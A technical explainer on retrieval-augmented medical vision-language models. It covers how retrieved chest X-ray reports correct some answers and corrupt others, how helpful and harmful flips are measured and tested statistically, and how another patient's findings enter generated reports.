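# How Retrieved Reference Cases Help and Harm the Answers of Medical Vision-Language Models

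## How a model is given similar earlier cases

A medical vision-language model is an AI system that takes a medical image and some text as input and answers in text. For example, it can answer yes or no to the question "Is there fluid around the lungs?" about a chest X-ray, or write a full radiology report on the same image. Such models make factual errors. A common way to reduce these errors is to search an archive for earlier patients whose images resemble the new one and add those patients' reports to the model's input. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

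A reference case is an earlier patient's image, report, or both, given to the model with the new image and question. The prompt is all the text and images the model receives, and the retrieval depth, k, is the number of reference cases in the prompt. When k = 0, the model receives only the new image and the question.

References correct some answers and introduce errors in others, and the balance changes with the number of references retrieved (k). Most of the evidence comes from chest X-rays and from models with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so these findings may not hold for larger models or other kinds of scan.

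### From one X-ray to a ranked list

In an invented example, a patient's new chest X-ray shows a small pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) on the right side and a heart of normal size. The hospital has an archive of earlier X-rays, each with a radiologist's report, and the system has to find the ones most like hers. Comparing the images pixel by pixel would work badly, because almost every pixel changes if a patient stands slightly to the left.

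The system first runs her X-ray through an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. No single number has a readable meaning, but the encoder is trained to give similar lists to items with similar content.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) built *BiomedCLIP*, an encoder of this kind that many later systems use. They collected 15 million figures with their captions from 4.4 million scientific articles and trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text. The training raised the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowered its similarity to other captions. This places images and texts in one shared space, where a picture of an effusion should lie close to a sentence about one.

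Similarity here usually means the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two lengths. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. For example, the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Real embeddings have more entries, such as the 512 in BiomedCLIP's.

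The system computes this score between the new X-ray and every stored case and keeps the k highest-scoring cases, a method called top-k retrieval. Designs differ in what they compare. *Reducing Hallucinations of Medical Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the new image with stored images and then fetches their reports. *RULE* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares the new image directly with the stored reports, which the shared space allows. Archives also differ greatly in size. *When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) searched 400 studies (a study is one examination with its images and report), while *HeteroRAG* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2025) assembled 1.1 million radiology images with reports. An exact comparison with every case is slow in a large archive, so Chu, Zhang and colleagues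 use an approximate search that is faster but slightly less accurate.

A similarity score of 0.94 does not mean there is a 94% chance that two patients have the same disease. Chest X-rays look so alike that, in the experiment by Idoko and colleagues, the best match for each one scored between 0.860 and 0.979, whether or not the two patients had any abnormality in common.

Researchers usually test a retriever by hiding an image's report among many others and counting how often the retriever ranks that report in the top five. On their own collection of 725,739 figures, Zhang and colleagues found the right match in the top five more than 77% of the time. When Chen and colleagues ran the same encoder on radiology images and reports, the rate was about 30%, while a retriever they trained on radiology alone reached 79%. The encoder probably did worse on radiology because a scan is much harder to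 tell from another scan than from a chart or a microscope slide. Even the 79% slightly overstates how well the retriever would work in practice, because a new patient's image has no report in the archive yet and the system can only look for the most similar one available.

### What the model receives

Once the system has its k cases, it pastes them into the prompt. The template of Xia and colleagues contains the question, the reference report and the new image, with the instruction "Please answer the question based on the image and report." Chu and colleagues put the references first, introduce each one with "This is the i-th similar image and its report for your reference", and put the question and the new image last. Neither template includes a rule for when the image and a report disagree. Idoko and colleagues point out that adding reports to the prompt gives the model no mechanism for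 checking them against the image.

It is an open question whether to give the model earlier patients' images as well as their reports. Chu and colleagues argue for including the images because similar patients still differ, and a model that has both patients' images can in principle compare them. They measured a small gain over reports alone. Chen and colleagues also added images in their own system but measured a small average loss, which they attributed to the images mostly repeating what was in the reports. The two experiments used different models and training, so the results do not really contradict each other, but they give little reason to expect much from the extra images.

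### Why use earlier patients at all

The main attraction is that the archive adds knowledge without retraining. A model's own knowledge sits in its parameters, and changing them takes data, computing power and a fresh round of testing. Adding a case to an archive takes one pass through the encoder. Idoko and colleagues embedded and indexed 500 studies in under ten minutes on a laptop's graphics processor. They note how appealing this is for hospitals with few specialists, which could use their own past reports to adapt a general model. The need is real. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR*, their description of a large public collection of chest X-rays, cite a count of 11 radiologists for the 12 million people of Rwanda in 2015. (The "without retraining" part comes with an asterisk, since both Xia and colleagues and Chen and colleagues ended up training their models further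 so that they would handle references better.)

Rare conditions are another reason to retrieve earlier cases. A model may have seen an unusual lesion only a few times in training, and one good match in the archive can supply the description it lacks. *AR-RRG* (2026), a paper on retrieval for X-ray reports, says that methods using outside knowledge describe rare lesions better and make the output easier to interpret. A clinician can read the reference reports, unlike the model's 7 billion parameters. However, the list of references shows only what was in the prompt, not which sentence, if any, changed the answer.

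A patient's own earlier scans are a different kind of evidence from other patients' cases, although the two can look much the same in a prompt. Radiologists routinely view a new X-ray beside the patient's previous ones, and some models imitate this. *TALON* (2026) compares a patient's current X-ray with earlier examinations to identify what is new, resolving, progressing or unchanged. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) uses a prompt that includes the patient's prior image and findings, where they exist, and an instruction to compare them thoroughly with the current image.

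If a patient's X-ray showed a pacemaker last year, she very probably still has it, but a pacemaker in someone else's X-ray is no evidence that she has one. Reports also contain sentences like "the effusion has decreased since last week", which describe one patient and are meaningless in another's report. Some tests combine a patient's own records with other patients' cases. *TemMed-Bench* (2025), for example, gives the model a patient's history and, in one setting, adds retrieved images of similar conditions. Idoko and colleagues kept the two sources separate by splitting their data by patient, so that no X-ray could retrieve another study of the same person. Without that precaution, a retriever can appear effective simply by finding the patient's own earlier studies.

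### The tasks and the data

Studies of reference cases mostly set one of two tasks. In the yes/no task, the model answers questions such as "Is there any pulmonary nodule?" Xia and colleagues gave radiology reports to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, which wrote questions with answers and then checked them. People then removed questions that had obvious faults or depended on several images or the patient's history. Chu and colleagues used a program to pick disease names out of the reports and a language model to decide from each report whether the patient had the disease. In both studies, another model produced the answer key from a radiologist's text, so a mistake in the report or in its processing counts as a mistake by the model under test.

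Every answer to a yes/no question is right or wrong, so a researcher can ask the same question with and without references and see exactly which answers changed. Report writing is closer to what a radiologist does but harder to score. References can add both a correct finding and a false one to the same report. Older scores count the words a generated report shares with the radiologist's report. A report can do well on those scores and still get the diagnosis wrong, because "there is an effusion" and "there is no effusion" differ by only one word.

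Three collections come up again and again:

| Collection | Images | Accompanying text | Test questions in *RULE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-ray images from 65,379 patients at a Boston hospital, 2011–2016 | Radiology reports from routine care | 3,470 on 700 images |
| IU-Xray | 8,121 chest X-ray images from Indiana | 3,996 radiology reports | 2,573 on 589 images |
| Harvard-FairVLMed | 10,000 images of the back of the eye, one per patient | Ophthalmologists' notes on glaucoma | 4,285 on 713 images |

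The eye collection differs from the others in its notes as well as in the organ it covers. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2024), who published the collection in *FairCLIP*, explain that its notes cover medication, family history and the results of other tests as well as the image. A reference from this collection can therefore add details of another patient's eye drops to the prompt, along with facts that no image of the eye could confirm or refute.

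Researchers often score the medical content of generated chest X-ray reports with CheXbert, a program that converts report text into 14 labels. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained it first on the output of an older rule-based program and then on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labelled. Twelve labels are abnormalities such as edema or pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), one is for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and one is "No Finding". CheXbert marks each of the first thirteen as positive, negative, uncertain or blank (not mentioned in the report). "No Finding" can only be positive or blank.

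CheXbert does this well on average. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of true labels it finds (maximum 1), was 0.798 on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, compared with 0.805 for a radiologist scored against a colleague's labels. But its score varies widely by condition, from 0.940 for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) to 0.664 for lung lesions and 0.534 for the rarer pleural abnormalities. A count of falsely added lung lesions is therefore less reliable than a count of falsely added atelectasis.

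The error count also depends on which labels are counted. Idoko and colleagues treat a finding as present only when CheXbert marks it positive, so a borrowed "possible pneumonia" is not counted as an error. They had to abandon an earlier labelling program because it used different vocabularies for the generated and original reports. It scored every mention of "pulmonary edema" as invented because the original's label was "Edema".

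### One set of references, two answers

Back to the invented patient with the small effusion and the normal heart. Suppose that the model, working from her X-ray alone, answers no to "Is there a pleural effusion?" and no to "Is the heart enlarged?" The first answer is wrong and the second is right. The system then retrieves three cases:

| Rank | Similarity score | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Lungs are clear. Heart size is normal. |
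| 2 | 0.94 | Small right pleural effusion. Heart size is normal. |
| 3 | 0.93 | Small pleural effusions on both sides. The heart is markedly enlarged. |

With all three in the prompt, the model answers yes to both questions. The references have corrected the first answer and made the second one wrong. The model still has one of the two answers right, so its accuracy hasn't changed. To detect these effects, researchers need separate rates for the answers that references help and those they harm.

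References can also lead a model to answer no when a finding is present. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the image showed a mass, but a retrieved report described an X-ray with no abnormalities. Their specially trained model still answered that there was a mass. A model that relied more on the text could well have missed it.

The invented case also shows why depth is hard to choose. At k = 1, the only reference describes clear lungs, and the model still misses the effusion. At k = 2, it could have got both answers right. At k = 3, the added reference describes another patient's enlarged heart, which may mislead the model. In 2024, Xia and colleagues pointed out that a few references may not cover what the question needs, while many may bring in irrelevant or inaccurate material that interferes with the answer. The scores in the table are no guide to the cut-off, since 0.95, 0.94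 and 0.93 are nearly identical, and the best depth for the next patient could be zero or five.

The system also cannot simply keep the good references and drop the bad ones, because a single report is often accurate for the new image in some respects and wrong in others. The third report, for example, is right about the effusion but wrong about the heart. *AR-RRG* attributes much of this problem to standard retrieval, which fetches entire reports covering several regions of the chest, even though only some of the findings are relevant to the new image. Increasing k by one adds another whole report. Xia and colleagues describe three or five references as the usual practice. In their experiments, Idoko and colleagues used three and Chu and colleagues used five, without varying the number by patient.

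## How helpful and harmful answers are counted

Accuracy alone is too coarse for choosing k, because the answers that retrieval corrects offset those it makes wrong, as happened with the invented patient.

### Four outcomes for every question

When a model answers a question once without references and once with k of them, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Right with k references | Wrong with k references |
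|---|---|---|
| **Right without references** | still right | harmed |
| **Wrong without references** | helped | still wrong |

The helpful rate, B(k), is the number of helped questions divided by the number of all questions. The harmful rate, H(k), is the number of harmed questions divided by the same total. Let S be the share of questions that the model gets right both times. Its accuracy without references is S + H(k), because the harmed questions were right at first. Its accuracy with references is S + B(k). Subtracting one from the other removes S:

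$$\text{accuracy}(k)=\text{accuracy}(0)+B(k)-H(k)$$

This is pure counting, so it holds for any model, any retriever and any k. It also means that two accuracies reveal only the difference between B(k) and H(k), never their sizes. Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions and get 750 right without references:

| System | Helped | Harmed | Right with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 10 | 770 |
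| Q | 200 | 180 | 770 |

Accuracy rises from 75% to 77% in both systems, but references turn 18 times as many correct answers into wrong ones in Q as in the other system. With these accuracies, the harmful rate could be anything from 0 to 23%, since it cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong with references.

The two systems also differ in how much they could improve. A perfect gate, which would discard the references whenever they would do harm, would raise P to 78% and Q to 95%. So when a system's helpful and harmful rates are both high, its references currently do a lot of harm, but it could gain a lot from using them more selectively.

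Machine-learning researchers call the harmed cell "negative flips" when a new model replaces an old one. Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, counted negative flips in text search, with no medical images involved. They replaced an older keyword method with three newer retrievers and called a search successful if at least one relevant passage appeared in the top k. On one collection of 3,452 questions, with k = 10, successful searches rose from 1,600 to 2,959, with 1,422 new successes and 63 losses. Every replacement improved the total on every collection and at every k from 1 to 50, but each also lost some searches that had worked before. At k = 1, these losses were 8.6% to 37.5% of the old method's successes.

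The size of the harmed cell also depends on what counts as a success. In one of Irankhah and Arif's collections, the questions need several passages. The loss rate there rose from about 2% to between 12% and 17% when they required all the relevant passages, instead of any one of them, to appear in the top ten. Yes/no questions about an image avoid most of this problem, but generated reports still have it and need other counts, such as retrieval-induced hallucinations (findings that appear in a retrieved report but not in the patient's own), along with a control for coincidence.

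### A share of which questions?

B(k) and H(k) are shares of all questions. Many papers instead divide the harmed questions by those answered correctly without references, and the helped questions by those answered incorrectly without them. These conditional rates give the chance that references will spoil a right answer or correct a wrong one. But subtracting one from the other doesn't give the net change in accuracy, because the rates have different denominators.

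*HYPER* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of this kind for medical exam questions in text form. In its system, a language model picks a provisional answer, writes three search queries based on it, and then answers again from the retrieved passages without seeing the provisional answer. Across four models and two question sets, the final answer was right for 39.8% of the questions with a wrong provisional answer (the correction rate) and wrong for 8.1% of those with a right one (the damage rate).

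The rates amount to roughly 1,019 corrected answers and 558 damaged ones, or 10.8% and 5.9% of all 9,448 answers. The correction rate is about five times the damage rate, but there were fewer than twice as many corrections because only 2,560 provisional answers were wrong, while 6,888 were right and could be damaged. The identity gives a final accuracy of 72.9% + 10.8% − 5.9% = 77.8%.

The conditional rates also imply a break-even point. If references correct a share c of the wrong answers and damage a share d of the right ones, they raise accuracy only when

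$$\text{accuracy}(0)<\frac{c}{c+d}$$

With c = 39.8% and d = 8.1%, the limit is about 83%. A model that started at 95% and had the same two rates would fall to about 89%, because it would have far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. A better model would probably have different rates, so the 83% is only an illustration. The pattern does appear in the data, though. Chang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, a stronger OpenAI model, on one of the question sets. It scored 93.0% without retrieval, 90.8% with plain retrieval and 93.5% with their own method. This is one reason to be careful about applying results from 7-billion-parameter models to stronger ones.

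A third kind of denominator depends on the quality of the references. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretations Persist*, studied an assistant that watches first-person video, tracks where the wearer is looking and retrieves three of its own notes on earlier moments. The task is far from radiology, but the counting problem is the same. They measured harmful flips only where all three earlier answers behind the notes were wrong (648 cases), and helpful flips only where all three were right (714 cases). They divided each count by all the cases in its group, including those where the assistant's answer without notes was already wrong, so it could not be harmed, or already right, so it could not be helped.

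With notes written as fluent interpretations, the harmful rate was 13.7% in the first group and the helpful rate was 50.6% in the second. Neither figure is an H(k) or B(k) for the whole assistant, because only 10.4% of the retrieved sets were entirely wrong and 28.6% were entirely right. The other 61.0% were mixed. If the 648 cases are typical of the entirely wrong sets, those sets contribute about 1.4 points to the overall harmful rate. The two published rates don't indicate what the mixed sets contribute. In radiology the mixed sets matter most, since a single report can be right about the effusion and wrong about the heart.

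The study also shows why researchers should report both rates. When the same notes held only the short original answers, harmful flips fell to 7.3% and helpful flips fell to 41.5%. Reporting only the drop in harmful flips would make the shorter notes look like an improvement with no downside.

### The over-reliance ratio

In *RULE*, Xia and colleagues chose yet another denominator. Their over-reliance ratio is the share of a retrieval-using model's errors that it did not make without references. In the notation used so far, it is

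$$\text{over-reliance ratio}=\frac{H(k)}{1-\text{accuracy}(k)}$$

For LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, the ratio was 47.42% on IU-Xray, 47.44% on Harvard-FairVLMed and 58.69% on MIMIC-CXR. About half of the errors were on questions the model could answer correctly by itself.

The paper gives neither the harmful rate nor the helpful rate, but both follow from the ratio and the accuracies in another of its tables. On IU-Xray, accuracy with plain retrieval was 77.15%, so 22.85% of the answers were wrong. Multiplying by 47.42% gives a harmful rate of 10.8%. Accuracy had risen by 1.68 points, so the helpful rate must have been 12.5%. The same steps work for the other two collections:

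| Collection | Accuracy without references | Accuracy with plain retrieval | Over-reliance ratio | Derived H(k) | Derived B(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IU-Xray | 75.47% | 77.15% | 47.42% | 10.8% | 12.5% |
| Harvard-FairVLMed | 63.03% | 66.21% | 47.44% | 16.0% | 19.2% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 75.79% | 67.35% | 58.69% | 19.2% | 10.7% |

The last two columns are derived from the ratios and accuracies and are not published results. The derivation assumes that both come from the same runs, which is the natural reading, though Xia and colleagues do not state it explicitly. If the ratios came instead from the runs used to calibrate the number of references, the harmful rates would be 10.1%, 9.2% and 13.8%. This would barely change the IU-Xray figure but would change the other two considerably.

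Taken at face value, the derived rates show how many answers the references changed in each direction. On IU-Xray, the references corrected about 322 of the 2,573 answers and made about 279 wrong, so almost a quarter changed even though accuracy rose by only 1.7 points. On MIMIC-CXR, they corrected answers nearly as often as on IU-Xray (10.7% against 12.5%), but accuracy fell by 8.4 points because they made correct answers wrong almost twice as often as on IU-Xray.

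Xia and colleagues attribute the unstable effect of plain retrieval to references that fail to cover the fine details of an image. They also note that MIMIC-CXR reports are very long and tend to confuse the model. Poor coverage should mainly leave wrong answers uncorrected, whereas confusing text should turn right answers into wrong ones. The derived rates fit the second explanation better, but the collections differ in too many ways for this to be conclusive.

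The over-reliance ratio is a poor measure for comparing systems, because its denominator, the total number of errors, changes along with the harm. Suppose one system makes 300 errors, 100 of them harmful, and another makes 120 errors, 80 of them harmful. The second system makes fewer errors of both kinds, yet its ratio is 67% and the first system's is 33%. The ratio can also stay nearly the same when the harm differs. IU-Xray and Harvard-FairVLMed have nearly equal ratios, but the derived harm is about 50% larger on Harvard-FairVLMed's eye images. The name is also a little misleading, because it suggests that the model relied too much on the references, when the researchers observed only that the answer changed from right to wrong after the references were added.

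The denominator can change even within one paper. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the same model on Harvard-FairVLMed in *MMed-RAG*, a later system from the same group. They first report that 43.31% of the questions the model originally answered correctly became wrong with retrieval, but later give 43.31% as the proportion of errors that come from retrieval interference. Both statements could be true only if the model gave as many right answers without references as wrong answers with them, and its accuracies are far from meeting that condition.

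The two *RULE* accuracies for this collection, 63.03% and 66.21%, help show which reading is more plausible. If 43.31% is a share of the originally right answers, the harmful rate is 27.3% and the helpful rate must be 30.5%, which means that plain retrieval corrected 82% of the wrong answers. If 43.31% is a share of the errors, the harmful rate is 14.6% and the helpful rate is 17.8%, close to the 16.0% and 19.2% derived from *RULE*. The second reading looks much more likely, but it is still a guess because *MMed-RAG* selects its references differently and its plain-retrieval accuracy may not have been 66.21%.

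The choice of denominator also affects how the remedy is judged. Xia and colleagues report that the 43.31% fell to 8.38% after further training. That is about 1% of all questions if the 8.38% is a share of the remaining errors, and about 5% if it is a share of the answers that were originally right.

Raw counts of flips have the same weakness. The training set for *MMed-RAG* includes 1,030 eye questions where retrieval corrected the answer and 1,135 where it made a correct answer wrong, but *MMed-RAG* built the set partly from questions whose answers had changed. Turning those counts into rates requires knowing how many questions they were drawn from.

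### Robustness across several depths

H(k) describes one depth at a time. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, proposed three measures that cover many depths at once. They tested 11 general-purpose language models on 1,891 text questions, with 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 retrieved documents in three orders. None of the questions involved medical images.

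The no-degradation rate is the share of all combinations of question, depth and order in which the answer with documents scores at least as well as the answer without them. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, an answer can degrade only by going from right to wrong, so the no-degradation rate is 1 minus the harmful rate, averaged over the depths and orders.

Retrieval size robustness is the share of cases in which an answer given with more retrieved documents is at least as good as the answers given with every smaller number above zero. For example, suppose a model answers a question correctly with 5 documents, wrongly with 10, correctly with 25, and wrongly with 50, 75 and 100. Only the answer at 25 meets this standard, so the model scores one out of five for that question. Because the comparison leaves out k = 0, a model that is right with no documents but wrong with 5 or more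 gets a perfect score on that question.

Order robustness measures how stable the score is when the same documents appear in a different order. For each question and depth, it is 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the score over the orders. With three orders and right-or-wrong answers, order robustness is 1 if all three results agree and about 0.06 if one differs.

With plain prompting, every model scored above 75% on the geometric mean of the three measures (the cube root of their product), and Cao and colleagues conclude that the models are generally robust. By the derivation above, plain retrieval in *RULE* would have no-degradation rates of about 89%, 84% and 81%. The 81% is for MIMIC-CXR, where references lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Robustness that seems high for web questions can still mean that one medical answer in five goes from right to wrong.

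The models did worst on the task that most resembles report writing, which was to produce long answers to customer-support questions. In a smaller test with 50 of those questions, size robustness was about 0.47. The score is low partly because long answers get graded scores, and any drop below the score at an earlier depth counts as a failure, however small. Random scores at six depths, with no ties, would give a size robustness of 0.29, so 0.47 is closer to chance than it seems. Cao and colleagues also tried a more lenient version based on the overall trend across depths, which gave higher values but ranked the models in the same order.

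A model that gives the same wrong answer at every depth gets full marks on all three robustness measures, so Cao and colleagues also report robustness multiplied by accuracy. In another calculation, they kept the best answer each model had produced at any depth so far, which raised accuracy by 8 points for GPT-5 and by 15 points for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. A real system could not do this, because picking the best answer requires knowing the right one, but the increase gives an idea of how many right answers the models found at one depth and lost at another.

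### Which differences could be chance

B(k) and H(k) are estimates because a test set is a sample of possible patients and questions. Since the same questions are answered with and without references, the results should be compared with a paired test, usually McNemar's, which uses only the questions whose result flipped. If references made no difference to accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. The test computes how often a split at least as uneven as the observed one would then occur by chance.

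Systems P and Q from the earlier example show why counting flips is better than comparing two accuracies. Both have the same accuracy gain, but only P's is distinguishable from luck. P had 30 helpful flips and 10 harmful ones, and 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly only about 0.2% of the time. Q had 200 and 180, and 380 tosses would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time.

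McNemar's test checks whether helpful and harmful flips are equally common, so a system that helped 200 patients and harmed 200 others would show "no significant difference". The rate of harmful flips therefore needs a separate estimate with its own confidence interval.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95 out of 100 repeated samples. For a single rate such as H(k), Irankhah and Arif use the Wilson interval, which behaves sensibly when counts are small. For example, if a pilot test finds no harmful flips in 50 questions, the Wilson interval still runs up to 7.1%. For the change in accuracy, their formula for the variance of the net gain leads to the approximate interval

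$$B-H\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{B+H-(B-H)^2}{n}}$$

where n is the number of questions. The more answers flip in either direction, the wider the interval. Applied to the derived *RULE* rates, it gives a change of +1.7 ± 1.9 points on IU-Xray, +3.2 ± 1.8 on Harvard-FairVLMed and −8.4 ± 1.8 on MIMIC-CXR. The small gain on IU-Xray could be nothing at all, while the loss on MIMIC-CXR is far too large for sampling error.

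Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the questions as independent. The 2,573 IU-Xray questions concern only 589 images, and one misleading report can make several answers about the same patient wrong. In the extreme case where all the questions about an image flip together, the interval for IU-Xray would be about ± 3.9 points. Ding and colleagues, who had many cases from one video, solved the same problem with a clustered bootstrap. This method repeatedly draws whole videos at random, allowing repeats, recalculates the result each time, and uses the spread of those results as the interval. A medical study can draw patients in the same way.

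A researcher who tests enough retrieval depths will find some that look good by luck, so comparing ten values of k requires a correction for multiple tests. Chang and colleagues applied two such corrections to 80 McNemar comparisons between their method and ten others. Of these, 57 remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings, and 35 after a stricter one that limits the chance of any false finding.

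These methods all account for the choice of questions, but not for the possibility that a model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Many systems generate words partly at random, and Cao and colleagues, who ran each setup once, note that answers from the commercial models they tested can vary even with the randomness set to zero.

Random changes in a model's answers inflate both the helpful and harmful rates, even though they cancel out in the accuracy. Suppose a model always gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, always gets 200 wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the remaining 100 right. Its accuracy is 75%. If it answers every question twice without references, about 25 answers will change from right to wrong and about 25 from wrong to right. If an experimenter added references before the second run and they had no effect, the experimenter would still report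 a harmful rate and a helpful rate of about 2.5% each.

More generally, let p_i be the probability that the model answers question i correctly without references, and q_i the probability that it does so with them. If the two runs are independent, the expected harmful rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[H]=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\,(1-q_i)$$

When references have no effect, q_i equals p_i, but every question that the model answers inconsistently still adds to the sum. To correct for this, a researcher can run the test without references at least twice and use the number of flips between those runs as the baseline for judging H(k). With five or ten runs each with and without references, the researcher can also estimate p_i and q_i for each question and find the ones on which the model really does worse with references.

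The *HYPER* results suggest how large this baseline can be. Chang and colleagues also had each model answer the questions by ordinary step-by-step reasoning, with no retrieved passages. Those answers were right on 35.7% of the questions that the provisional answer had got wrong, and wrong on 11.1% of those it had got right. Most of the 39.8% correction rate would therefore have appeared without retrieval, and the 8.1% damage rate is lower than the 11.1% from answering again. The models used their most probable words in these runs, so the flips came mainly from the changed instructions, not random sampling. Changes to the prompt are a second source of false flips, because adding references always changes the prompt.

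Cao and colleagues saw something similar when they let models decide whether to search. GPT-5 searched on only 33% of the questions. On the rest it had no documents and should have answered much as it did without retrieval, yet its robustness fell. They suspect that the description of the search tool in the prompt alone changed its answers.

The *RULE* figures have no such baseline because the published tables give a single number for each collection. Chance alone would produce about as many helpful flips as harmful ones, so it cannot explain why the share of answers harmed by references on MIMIC-CXR was 8.4 percentage points higher than the share helped. On IU-Xray, where the derived rates are 10.8% and 12.5%, chance could account for an unknown part of both.

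## How another patient's findings enter a report

When a model writes a full report with reference cases in its prompt, the report can include findings that apply only to another patient. In September 2026, Idoko and colleagues measured how often this happens and traced the problem from the finished report back to the retriever.

The researchers took 500 chest X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR, put 400 in the archive and kept 100 for testing. BiomedCLIP picked the three archive studies most similar to each test X-ray. LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters and no special training in radiology, then wrote three reports for each test X-ray: one from the image alone, one with the three retrieved reports in the prompt, and one with three reports chosen by the researchers because they conflicted with the patient's diagnosis. The retrieved reports count as "relevant" references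 and the conflicting ones as "mismatched", although "relevant" means only that the images had similar embeddings. CheXbert labelled the findings in the generated, retrieved and original reports.

### What the retriever picked

In 55 of the 100 test studies, at least one reference shared an abnormality with the patient. Another 28 of the test X-rays had no abnormality to share, so 76% of the 72 abnormal ones got a matching reference. Only about 27% of the findings in the references appeared in the patient's own report. Idoko and colleagues call the retrieval far from random. They are probably right, but they did not measure how often three randomly drawn reports would have matched. Random matches could be quite common in a hospital archive full of effusions and enlarged hearts.

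Results were much worse for normal X-rays. Of the 28, 24 received at least one abnormal reference, which put another patient's disease in the prompt. With deliberately mismatched references the count was 23, so by this measure ordinary retrieval was no better at protecting healthy patients.

Chance explains part of this result. If about 28% of the archive is normal, as in the test set, three randomly drawn cases will all be normal only 2% of the time (0.28³), so about 27 of the 28 normal X-rays will get at least one abnormal reference. BiomedCLIP did only slightly better than that. The count also depends on k, the number of references retrieved. The single most similar case was abnormal for 15 of the 28, and each further reference may add a disease to the prompt. An archive with more normal studies should lower these numbers, which is why Idoko and colleagues say that its balance of normal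 and abnormal cases matters for patients.

### Why similar images can show different diseases

Idoko and colleagues' explanation is that image embeddings mostly reflect anatomy and the way the hospital took the image, and reflect disease much less. A made-up embedding with three numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the first two numbers depend on the patient's posture and the X-ray machine, and the third on the amount of fluid around the lungs. The new patient is healthy and has the embedding (8, 6, 0). The archive holds two cases:

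| Archive case | Embedding | Cosine with the new patient |
|---|---|---|
| Same posture and machine, with an effusion | (8, 6, 1) | 0.995 |
| Different posture and machine, healthy | (6, 8, 0) | 0.960 |

The patient with the effusion ranks first because cosine similarity gives most weight to the largest numbers in the embedding, which here have nothing to do with disease. The third number does encode the diagnosis, and a program that used only that number would never get the diagnosis wrong.

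Real encoders have shown the same pattern. In *Beyond the Embedding Bottleneck*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied encoders for chest CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images. In one of them, 2 of the 512 independent directions in which embeddings can differ accounted for 90% of the variation between scans. A simple classifier that used only those two directions could barely detect abnormalities, with an average AUROC of 0.552. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random scan with the finding higher than a random scan without it, so guessing gets 0.5. A classifier that used the half of the directions with the least variation reached 0.746.

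*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 public encoders with a radiologist on chest X-rays. In each trial, the radiologist chose which of two X-rays was clinically more similar to a third, and the researchers checked whether each encoder's embeddings gave the same choice. BiomedCLIP's embeddings matched the radiologist in 46% of 300 trials, and in 40% of the 77 trials where only one candidate shared a finding with the third X-ray. None of the 18 encoders did reliably better than chance. The task is somewhat subjective, but two radiologists agreed on 73 of 100 trials, more than chance would predict. BiomedCLIP's embeddings do contain diagnostic information, since simple classifiers trained on them reached an average AUROC of 0.765 over 14 findings. Classifiers could also identify the maker of the X-ray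 machine 86% of the time, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common of the 15 makers.

A retriever takes the best few images from hundreds or thousands, rather than choosing between two given candidates. Singla, Koos and colleagues (2025), in *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model*, tested this more directly by counting how many of the top five X-rays matched the new one. With RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, 87% matched in view (from the front, back or side), 81% in the patient's sex and 34% in disease. These figures are not quite comparable because the test had eight diseases and only two sexes. If the groups were equally large, chance alone would give 33% for view, 50% for sex and 12.5% for disease. RAD-DINO then achieved about 80% of the possible improvement over chance for view, 62% for sex and 24% for disease. So it did retrieve by disease to some extent, though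 its training data included the collection used for the disease test.

CT results are, if anything, more discouraging. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a retrieval test that mixed one CT scan showing the right abnormality with 99 that did not. The best encoder ranked that scan in its top ten 13.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random ordering. The researchers found no evidence to support using this kind of retrieval in clinical practice and recommended keyword searches instead.

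Idoko and colleagues suspect that retrieval looked worse in their archive of 400 studies than it would in a full-sized one. A larger archive would surely help, but perhaps not by much. Liang and colleagues searched about 49,000 CT scans and measured how much the lung abnormalities in the ten nearest scans overlapped with the patient's. The overlap averaged 0.351 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an ideal choice from the same archive would have given 0.992, so the archive contained good matches that the search using embeddings missed.

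The choice of encoder also changes whose findings end up in the prompt. In Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' comparison, two of the encoders shared, on average, fewer than one of the ten nearest neighbours they found for an X-ray. A hospital that replaced its encoder could therefore change nearly all the reference cases it retrieves.

### What reached the reports

The unsuitable references would be harmless if the model ignored whatever did not fit the image. LLaVA-1.5 did not:

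| | No references | Relevant references | Mismatched references |
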